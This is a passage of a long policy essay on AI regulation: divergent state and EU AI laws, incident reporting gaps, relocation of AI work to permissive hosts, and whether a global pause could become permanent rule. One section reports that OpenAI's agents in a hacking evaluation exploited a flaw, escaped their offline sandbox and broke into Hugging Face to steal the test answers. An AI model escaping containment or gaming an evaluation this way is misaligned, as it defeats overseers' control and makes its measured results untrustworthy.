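According to GlobalCapital's *What happened to the dream of consistent regulation?*, the United States, Britain and Switzerland broke with Basel after the crisis because they wanted tougher rules than other countries would accept. All three had large banks to rescue. A country has a reason to tighten its rules if it expects to pay for a failure, and to loosen them if it expects others to pay. Romano's reviewers could refuse a reckless exception only to a country that had joined the system.

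### Europe's political divisions

Some historians credit the same process with making Europe rich. In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones argued that competition between states limited the damage any one ruler could do. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, many French Protestants took their skills to England, the Netherlands and Prussia. Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) emphasises thinkers, who wrote for readers across Europe and could flee a hostile ruler or print a banned book abroad. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel traces the pattern to the fall of the Roman Empire, which had ruled most Europeans. No later state came close to doing so.

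Critics point out that India was also divided for long periods and did not industrialise first, while China under the Song dynasty produced movable type and gunpowder weapons. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), finds that the richest parts of China kept pace with those of Europe until the late eighteenth century, when Europe had been divided for over a thousand years. He gives more weight to coal and American colonies. Division also meant frequent war. The Thirty Years' War alone may have reduced the population of the German lands by a quarter. Europe survived its wars, but this does not show that a divided world would survive mistakes with much more powerful technology. The thesis is also mostly about people and ideas crossing borders, not companies moving dangerous projects.

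### What AI laws have taught so far

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has a broader AI Act. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports when New York's law takes effect, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audits in Illinois. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new European dates.

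| Law | Main duties | Position in December 2026 | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | Whether outsiders can hold companies to published promises |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, but with 72 hours to report | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Whether faster reports are more useful |
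| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Whether auditors find what companies leave out |
| EU high-risk duties | Manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight in uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | What detailed duties cost and prevent |

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to provide much evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a new coding model without safeguards that the company's published framework required. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders could check the release against OpenAI's promises because the company had published them. A Stanford Law School *Gap Analysis* (2026) of SB 53 objects that such promises are only "disclosure of intentions", and that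 the law includes no check on whether the models are safe.

A more serious test came in July. OpenAI was evaluating how well its AI agents could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards and confined them to an environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

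*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may not have had to report the hack. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical incident. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. At a hearing in August, a state official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The public knew about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

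New York and Illinois define a critical incident in the same words as California, so all three laws have the same gap and will miss the same events. This is Romano's problem on a small scale, because the three governments could have tried different definitions. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect, so New York could not have learned from California's results.

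This mistake was survivable, though, and work to correct it has begun. In August OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, wider incident reporting, power to order an emergency shutdown and limits on AI that designs its own successors. These are still proposals. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack, but Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so Wiener's claim can't be tested.

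Secrecy slows learning between states. According to Arnold and Llerena, incident reports don't have to contain much more than a date and a short summary, and some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use of their models. SB 53 also requires California's public reports to omit trade secrets, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Arnold and Llerena point to the EU's AI Act as a better arrangement because it lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries that have agreed to protect it.

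Illinois will require audits from 2028. California's legislature dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. A safer record in Illinois would be hard to credit to its audits, because the two states regulate the same few companies, which sell the same models in both. Instead of comparing safety records, regulators can compare what each of them discovers about the same company.

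Banking offers a precedent. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn, on a fixed rotation. Because the bank stayed the same, differences in the ratings pointed to differences between supervisors. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, and banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervision. State regulators complained that two of the study's four authors worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the supervisors it compared (*Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, American Banker). AI regulators could use the same method by comparing a company's Illinois audit with the summary of internal risks that the company sends to California every three months.

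The European duties would suit comparison better than laws about catastrophes, because a flawed hiring system can harm enough people for researchers to count without endangering the world. But the duties for uses such as hiring have been delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. So far, other governments have learned mainly that a legislature can write detailed duties faster than experts can agree on the technical standards companies need to meet them.

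### Copying before the results are in

Copying spreads good rules, but it also removes the differences between jurisdictions that would reveal a bad one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named one form of copying the *Brussels effect*. When the EU sets a strict standard, a company that wants to sell there may find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world. After the EU required phones to have USB-C charging ports, for example, Apple put them on iPhones everywhere. A company that has paid to comply may then press other governments to hold its competitors to the same standard.

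Europe can therefore change the products people use in countries that never voted for its rules. A good standard then protects more people with few drawbacks, but a bad one spreads the mistake and leaves few places where anyone could observe the alternative. European rules may be especially likely to spread this way for AI models, because training a separate model for each jurisdiction is expensive. A duty to test a model before release would probably change the version sold everywhere, but a duty to tell European users that they are talking to a machine could apply in Europe alone.

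EU rules have the same effect on the bloc's members. *The systemic risk of international financial regulation (Part 2)*, from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, argues that the EU's "monopoly of regulation" led to a cap on bankers' bonuses and that the cap increased risk. Britain scrapped the cap in 2023, after leaving the EU, so researchers can now compare Britain with the EU.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies and says it has already inspired laws in New York and Illinois. The states could learn more from each other by varying their rules. For example, one might require reports of any unexpected behaviour during testing, and another only of successful break-ins. After a year, they could compare which rule had caught more of the important incidents.

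### Federal preemption

A federal law could end these experiments through *preemption*, displacing state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law, and has contested every federal attempt since then.

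Congress can preempt state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft covered state laws on AI development and would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

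Congress has not enacted preemption as of early December, and Democrats will control both houses from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that state laws will continue to differ but says the new Congress could produce a federal standard. States' freedom to test stricter rules would depend on whether that standard is a minimum or a maximum. Under a minimum, Illinois could keep its audits and other states could learn from the results. A three-year freeze that covered those audits could stop them before they began. The federal audits in the June draft would also produce evidence, perhaps better evidence, but there would be no stricter state for comparison. SB 53 already leaves room for a federal minimum, since California may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are substantially equivalent or stricter.

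## How dangerous AI work can move to the most permissive host

Different rules in different places let governments learn from each other, but they also let a developer choose the rules it prefers. If a project could cause a global catastrophe, banning it in one country protects nobody once it resumes in another. How easily it can resume depends on which parts have to move.

### What can cross a border

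An AI project needs researchers, chips and usually a company. Training produces the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Each of these four can move to another country without the others. The table ranks them from most to least mobile and gives rough estimates of how long each takes to move.

| What moves | What the move takes | Can the government it leaves stop it at the border? |
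|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Minutes or hours, at almost no cost | No, because a copy travels over the internet |
| A training run on rented chips | Days or weeks, plus the rent | No, because the chips are already abroad |
| The company's legal seat | Weeks or months, plus lawyers and taxes | No, but it can put pressure on people and assets that stay behind |
| Researchers | Months, plus visas and moving families | Yes, but only by taking away their freedom to leave |
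| Chips and data centres | Months for chips, years for buildings and power | Yes, at least for large shipments |

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) contrasts physical goods, which governments can seize at a port, with digital goods, which cost almost nothing to copy and never pass through one. Port seizures make it hard to keep selling banned cars from abroad, though drugs are small enough to get through. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a drive smaller than a phone, and a ten-gigabit connection can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. A large data centre is at the other end of this ranking, because smugglers can move some chips but not a whole site. OpenAI has estimated that a five-gigawatt site could cost $100 billion, according to a report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

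Developers who rent chips can move their work to another country without moving the chips. A developer of a small, specialised model can choose among the two dozen or so countries with training chips in public clouds, but a frontier developer has few options beyond the United States and China.

Knowledge also moves with people. Abiri cites 2022 data in which 47 per cent of top AI researchers had taken their first degree in China. Confidentiality agreements can protect particular secrets, but not the general skill that researchers take to their next job.

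A company can easily move its legal seat, but the move may not put it beyond the reach of its old government. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, has Chinese founders and moved to Singapore in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China then ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds, and in August 2026 Manus announced that it would become independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The company had also considered incorporating in China.

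### How governments and companies respond to each other

Lancieri and colleagues model regulation as a game with three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate. It normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police, inspectors and courts.
2. Companies comply or evade. Evading means moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first one. If both options cost too much, companies withdraw from the market.
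3. The government tolerates the evasion or fights it, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad.

The steps can repeat several times. Eventually the government has no regulation, companies comply, some comply while others evade, or companies leave the market.

Google evaded European copyright law by scanning books for Google Books in the United States, where the doctrine of fair use protected it. Europeans could search the results, but EU copyright law did not cover scanning done elsewhere. When an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress responded in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which makes American companies hand over data under a warrant wherever the server is. Competition authorities had already extended their reach in a similar way, and they now prosecute cartels that raise prices at home even if the members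 made their agreement abroad. Google and Meta chose to withdraw from China because they were unwilling to meet some of the government's requirements.

Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is "relatively rare", partly because companies expect governments to respond. But a government's response works only against a company with something to lose in that country, such as customers, staff or money. Most frontier developers have all three. A group that trains a pathogen-design model for its own use may have none, and a ban most needs to stop developers like this.

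Governments also respond to each other, and the model has four possible outcomes for the world:

- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries tolerate each other's differences, as they mostly do in consumer protection.
- **Harmonisation.** Governments bring their rules closer together, as competition authorities partly did for mergers.
- **The Brussels effect.** Companies adopt one jurisdiction's strict standard everywhere.
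- **Fragmentation.** Every country insists on its own rules, and companies make separate products or leave.

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because governments care too much about leading in AI to accept foreign rules. They say this could change if countries came to agree that AI threatens humanity. Of the four outcomes, only harmonisation could remove permissive hosts altogether, and only if every capable host took part.

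### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The European Union designed its AI Act to cover companies abroad from the start. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), the Act covers AI that a provider places on the EU market or puts into service there, wherever the provider is based. It also covers systems whose output people use in the EU. Providers outside the EU may need to appoint a representative inside it, and fines for the most serious breaches reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue.

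The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) objects that this can apply to companies with hardly any connection to Europe. An American employer might face European authorities because its software rejected a European job applicant.

The Act's reach is too short for catastrophic risk because it depends on where people sell or use the AI. A company outside the EU can train a dangerous model without any obligations under the Act, as long as it keeps the model and its output out of the EU. Apple and Meta have withheld new models from Europe, saying its regulation is unpredictable. Withholding a model protects Europeans from a faulty product, but not from a virus that somebody designs with the model elsewhere.

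Companies may also stay in Europe and use the Act's exceptions. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. They expect some companies to respond with *avoision*, obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, a company might label commercial work as scientific research, because the Act exempts systems built solely for research. There is little evidence of this so far, so Yew and colleagues rely on precedents such as Japan's whaling programme, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption.

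Developers may also be able to avoid EU copyright law by training their models abroad, much as Google scanned its books abroad. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues say it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU.

### Why a host might choose to be permissive

A host keeps most of the jobs and tax revenue from a project but bears only part of the risk. Suppose a project would bring its host $10 billion and carries a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected cost is $1 trillion. A country with half a per cent of the world economy would bear about $5 billion of that, so it would gain by allowing the project. A country with a quarter of the world economy would bear $250 billion and should refuse. This calculation ignores the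 possibility that a catastrophe could kill the host's own leaders, so it best describes a government that doubts the danger or thinks only about money.

Companies can encourage a government to be permissive by sharing what they gain from moving there. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. Similar competition could develop under the EU's AI Act, which requires member states to set up *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies test AI under official supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will exploit differences between the sandboxes.

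Yet countries with small AI industries have not generally offered themselves as havens. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have drafted some of the most demanding bills in its sample, while jurisdictions with more developed AI industries have chosen voluntary approaches. Twenty jurisdictions are too few to establish a pattern, and drafting a bill commits a government to little. But a country may find it easier to be strict when it has no large AI companies to lose.

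### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe competition over AI as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. If this description is right, each government will allow dangerous work unless something outside the game stops it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2026 essay that the game may be closer to a *stag hunt*. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter should go after the stag if he trusts the others to do the same, and otherwise settle for a hare.

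Carlsmith imagines two countries, yours and a rival, that could rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. To compare the choices, suppose you value extinction at 0, a world led by the rival at 50, a world where neither dominates at 75, and a world led by your country at 100. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

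| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You rush** | 35 | 50 |
| **You hold back** | 20 | 67.5 |

If its rival rushes, a country does better by rushing too, since it gets 35 instead of 20. If its rival holds back, the country does better by holding back too. Once both hold back, neither has a reason to change course, even without a treaty or a world government.

The result depends on how much the countries dislike each other. If you valued a world led by the rival at less than about 11, and a shared world at halfway between that and 100, you would do better to rush even if the rival held back, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. But Carlsmith points out that a second rushed project may add to the danger of the first, in which case holding back could be best whatever the rival does.

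Trust matters as well. With the values in the table, you should hold back only if you think the rival is at least 46 per cent likely to do the same. A single rival who is 90 per cent likely to hold back is well above that threshold. Eight such rivals, deciding independently, would all hold back only 43 per cent of the time, so with the same values you should rush. Mutual restraint in a stag hunt is therefore much more likely between two superpowers than among many capable hosts.

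Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a government that assumes its rival will defect may give the rival a reason to defect. But he accepts that a player who does not believe in the danger may rush regardless, and would not want an agreement for everyone to slow down. That player thinks the 50 per cent figure is wrong, and the game is then neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma.

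### Have AI developers moved?

No leading AI developer is known to have moved its research abroad to escape a safety rule, though several have suggested that they or others might. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would cease operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, the German broadcaster DW reported. Leaving would have meant giving up a market rather than moving its main laboratory, which was already in San Francisco.

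Other warnings are also weaker than they sound. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but its concern was an energy shortage. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43 per cent of British technology founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Not all of them were AI developers, and access to capital and talent was part of the reason.

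In 2026 some companies asked for stricter rules where they already operated. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic told the governor that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*.

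This doesn't show that developers would stay under a ban. California's law requires companies to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and they would give up far more by moving than by complying. Some organisations may also choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules, which *To Build or Not to Build* (2026) calls *regulatory flight*. A count of relocations would not include those decisions.

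Cryptocurrency provides a better test of how quickly mobile work can respond. In an *initial coin offering*, a venture raises money by selling digital tokens. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that securities law could apply to many of these sales. In *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026) counted monthly offerings in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021, and adjusted for each region's usual level and the worldwide boom. After the SEC's report, Europe had about 14 more offerings a month than the other regions' experience would predict. The increase remained when they left out Europe's main cryptocurrency hubs.

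Sharma and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the American report caused the shift. They had only eight regions to compare, and places such as Switzerland and Malta were trying to attract the business at the time. They also assigned each venture to the place where its company was registered, where they could, so some of the shift may reflect where ventures registered rather than where they operated.

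Factories respond differently to regulation. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. A factory is expensive to rebuild, and a stricter rule may add little to its total costs. AI data centres are also hard to move, but company registrations and model weights can move as easily as a coin offering. Developers who want to escape a rule are therefore likely to look first for ways to do so without moving their data centres.

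### Are the leading AI states already the permissive hosts?

The United States, where most leading developers are, is already among the least restrictive places to build advanced AI, which weakens the fear that they will leave for somewhere more permissive. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) points out that even California sets no substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Lancieri and colleagues, in an article for the site ProMarket, suggest that American deregulation in 2025 may have encouraged companies to move to the United States.

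China is stricter in some ways. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public, and Abiri reports that Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. But those rules focus heavily on the content chatbots produce for the public, and a laboratory can do dangerous work without offering a service to the public.

So the immediate problem is what the leading states allow at home. That would change if one of them imposed a serious ban, because every capable country without the ban would then be more permissive. The ban might still delay dangerous work, because developers would lose access to a large share of the world's chips and rebuilding that capacity elsewhere would take years. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the work would eventually resume abroad.

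Governments often cite this fear as a reason not to regulate at all. Abiri calls the result *mutually assured deregulation*, because each country removes safeguards to get ahead and all end up less safe. He argues that deregulating makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all three.

Loosening regulation to gain a lead in AI makes a country safer only if the lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Regulation must also slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that clear procedures can speed them up, as in a British regulatory sandbox for financial companies that cut the time to authorisation by 40 per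 cent. Finally, the security gained from leading must outweigh the new dangers, which would remain even if rivals caught up within months.

The argument about lasting leads is persuasive for ordinary competition, but less so if a few months' lead lets AI speed up its own development until rivals can no longer catch up. The evidence on speed mostly concerns rules that companies can satisfy, whereas a ban burdens the project it forbids however well the procedure is designed. Abiri's case is also about countries that want to lead, but a small host that only wants investment can profit from deregulating even if it never leads.

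Abiri's evidence that AI spreads quickly makes sacrificing safety for a lead look foolish, but it also means that one careful country cannot stop a dangerous capability from spreading once another has developed it.

### Open-weight models

A user of an open-weight model can benefit from a permissive host without moving anything there. Suppose the United States banned training a certain kind of model and China did not. A Chinese developer could legally train the model and publish the weights, and an American company could download them. Nobody would have broken American law unless it also restricted the model's use.

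Some American companies already use models trained in China under Chinese rules. Airbnb, for example, has used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in its customer service. Airbnb was not evading a ban, but a company could evade one by downloading a foreign model in the same way. A government could respond by barring such models from public contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

Such restrictions would apply to use. A government can check how a large company uses a model much more easily than it can stop downloads, but the restrictions would do little to stop one person from running a model in secret. The developer also has no practical way to recall published copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it to weaken its safeguards. The same is true of leaked copies. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, other developers soon built many new models from them.

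The EU's AI Act makes this route easier in one respect, because it exempts open-source models from some duties unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. Hardware still limits what people can do with a downloaded model, because the largest models need expensive chips to run. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, governments may have that long to prepare before it appears in one that anyone can download.

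## How a global safety regime could turn into permanent rule

If an AI project can move to any country that allows it, stopping it requires an enforcer with power in every country. A safety regime would become permanent rule only if that enforcer misused its power and also escaped correction. An agency that badly exceeds its mandate can still be corrected as long as voters or member states can shut it down.

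### Why a world state might outlast other tyrannies

Bryan Caplan's guess of a 5 per cent chance of a lasting world tyranny comes from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), where he argues as follows:

1. Revolt at home rarely ends a totalitarian regime. Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions starved, and Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany.
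2. Such a regime therefore ends when foreigners defeat it, or when new leaders lose the will to continue, as happened after Stalin and Mao died.
3. New leaders lose that will largely because they can see that people in freer countries are richer and happier.
4. A regime can cut off contact with those countries, but then it stops learning from them, falls behind and becomes easy to conquer.
5. A world state would have no freer countries for its officials to envy and no rivals to fall behind. It could stagnate safely.

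The evidence is thin, and Caplan admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. North Korea, one of his two examples of a closed state, has lasted since 1948 without its neighbours overwhelming it, so outside pressure may be weaker than he thinks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought totalitarian states down, and a world state would eliminate only war with other states.

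Technology might solve a regime's succession problem. Caplan imagines brain scans that keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party, and drugs that keep a dictator alive indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human supporters. These tools would help a national dictatorship too, so a world of many states offers less protection than it used to.

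Caplan also estimates that the chance of a lasting world tyranny is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. Together with his overall estimate of 5 per cent, this implies that he gives a single world state at most a 20 per cent chance, because 25 per cent of 20 per cent is 5 per cent. The estimates also imply that he mainly fears countries merging. Taken literally, they put the risk at 0.1 per cent under a treaty that bans a few kinds of AI and keeps every state independent.

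But he expects some treaties to grow in scope. In his example, governments tire of negotiating environmental problems one at a time, adopt a single binding policy and press the hold-outs to join. Environmental policy affects the whole economy, so the agency in charge ends up making many of the decisions national governments used to make. An AI agency could gain similar power if most businesses came to depend on AI.

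Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the current system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy but might decay, and then no free country would be left outside it. A reader of his Econlib preview pointed out that a world federation would also have no foreign enemy, which is a dictator's usual excuse for emergency powers, but illegal AI laboratories might serve as an excuse just as well.

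A safety regime that became a tyranny might not even keep people safe. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of Hitler's plan to invade. If AI inspectors feared their superiors, they could miss the accident they were there to prevent. Caplan is not especially alarmed, and wrote on Econlib that anyone frightened by his chapter is taking him too seriously.

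### Monitoring that spreads from chips to researchers

A safety regime would probably begin by monitoring chips, since large data centres are expensive and hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute required halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If the leading developers paused and efficiency kept improving at that rate, an illegal project with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

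Suppose a treaty requires a licence for every training run above 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). To keep covering equally capable models, the limit would have to fall to 10^24 in four and a half years. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Peter Barnett of *The Closing Window*), estimated the cost of 10^24 FLOP at about $1 million in 2023. He thinks that much computation could eventually be enough to train human-level AI. A brain that performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly Carlsmith's central estimate, would perform 10^24 in about thirty years.

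Chips also get cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, according to Matthew Barnett's figures, so even a ban that made chips about ten times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade.

Once a dangerous training run costs no more than a house, inspectors cannot find it by watching large data centres. They would have to watch researchers and what they tell each other. Matthew Barnett concludes that halting progress in algorithms would probably take a worldwide police force that suppresses what people now consider free speech. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he calls the surveillance needed for high confidence in such a halt "extremely scary", and much scarier than monitoring chips. He thinks a determined government could enforce a ban on algorithmic research at home, as governments already do with research on chemical weapons. Checking for secret research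 in a rival country would be much harder.

A short pause might not need any of this. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute alone. Algorithms might also improve more slowly during a pause because researchers need chips to test their ideas, although AI that does research could speed up progress again. Controls on compute would be less effective if they started later. Peter Barnett fears that restraint will become impossible at some point, and shortly before then, only its most intrusive forms might still work.

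Caplan doubts that surveillance alone makes tyranny last. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat was sceptics inside the party. On his account, tools for monitoring AI researchers would become most dangerous when rulers used them to check the loyalty of their own officials.

### A regulator that needs its rivals' secrets

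Within one country, a regulator can judge AI without owning any. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but does not build them. Carlsmith imagines AI companies working under similar rules. Before taking a risky step, a company would send a government body a *safety case*, a detailed argument that the step is safe, which the body could approve or refuse. The company would keep control of its AI, and its competitors would not learn its secrets.

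Approval and control are harder to keep separate when the applicants are rival states. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve a new system, and the body cannot judge the system without studying its algorithms. If some of the staff come from China, or might secretly work for it, American officials will assume that the algorithms will leak. Leaked algorithms could also reach illegal projects, which would shorten the time that any pause could gain.

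Governments might respond by pooling their secrets in one international project, but then the people who approve the most capable AI would also hold it. Governments might instead approve nothing, which would make the ban indefinite. Or one coalition might judge everyone else's AI without any outside review of its own. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted verification and more neutral inspectors as possible solutions, but nobody has yet shown that either would satisfy two superpowers.

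### Enforcement by one dominant coalition

Some governments may refuse to join, and someone would then have to restrain them. Carlsmith describes a range of possible regimes, from restraint imposed by one country on the rest to restraint that every country accepts freely. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something towards the coercive end of that range, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. The same coalition could enforce a ban, though safety was not Amodei's main subject. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, counts restraint through military dominance among his central worries, even when the dominant coalition is democratic.

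A coalition that can close any laboratory on earth, including one in a nuclear-armed state, can also make other demands that nobody can refuse. Even if its members remain democracies whose voters can replace their leaders, people in other countries have no vote in those elections, so for most of the world the coalition's rule could be permanent.

An agreement that the United States and China both wanted would need much less force. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* suggests that states may be closer than commonly assumed to seeing a moratorium as in their own interest, citing the growth of official concern in 2023 and 2024. That evidence includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Carlsmith doubts that every country would sign voluntarily even in optimistic scenarios, and names North Korea as a likely exception.

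### A temporary ban that nobody can lift

In 2023 Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He counted a pause as indefinite if legal restrictions delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world without regulation, and had no fixed, predictable end date. Such a pause need not be permanent, and his figure is not an estimate of the chance of tyranny.

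Governments could impose such a ban deliberately, keep extending a temporary one, or set safety requirements that no developer can meet. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a complete phase-out. Its last reactors closed in 2023. Other moratoriums have ended. After about three years, the United States lifted its 2014 moratorium on funding for experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous.

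Matthew Barnett expects an AI ban to behave more like Germany's. Good behaviour in tests will not reassure people who fear that a system is hiding its intentions, and he doubts that companies could prove their systems safe even within decades. Lifting the ban would also become riskier each year as chips improved, because developers could suddenly train much more capable models, and that risk would give officials another reason to wait.

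A ban can last for decades without becoming permanent rule. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is more than sixty years old, and nobody needed a world government to enforce it. Matthew Barnett argues that a pause on AI lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this conclusion uncertain. His first reason is that a country that broke the ban could become immensely rich, and governments have failed to close tax havens, which offer much smaller gains. His second is that training would become so cheap that enforcement would have to reach individuals.

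Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, is more confident. She argued in the same 2023 debate that a global pause would probably fail, and that even a successful one would do more harm than good because the world government needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. Her argument about tyranny relies largely on Matthew Barnett's, so their agreement is not independent evidence. She also warns that lifting the ban all at once could let one or a few AI systems pull far ahead of everything else, because computing power would keep getting cheaper during the pause. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Banning chip research as well would avoid this jump, but it would give the enforcers even more to control.

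Matthew Barnett would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the case for catastrophe was too abstract to justify that. There is more evidence now, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but an AI escaping from a test environment is still a long way from one destroying civilisation.

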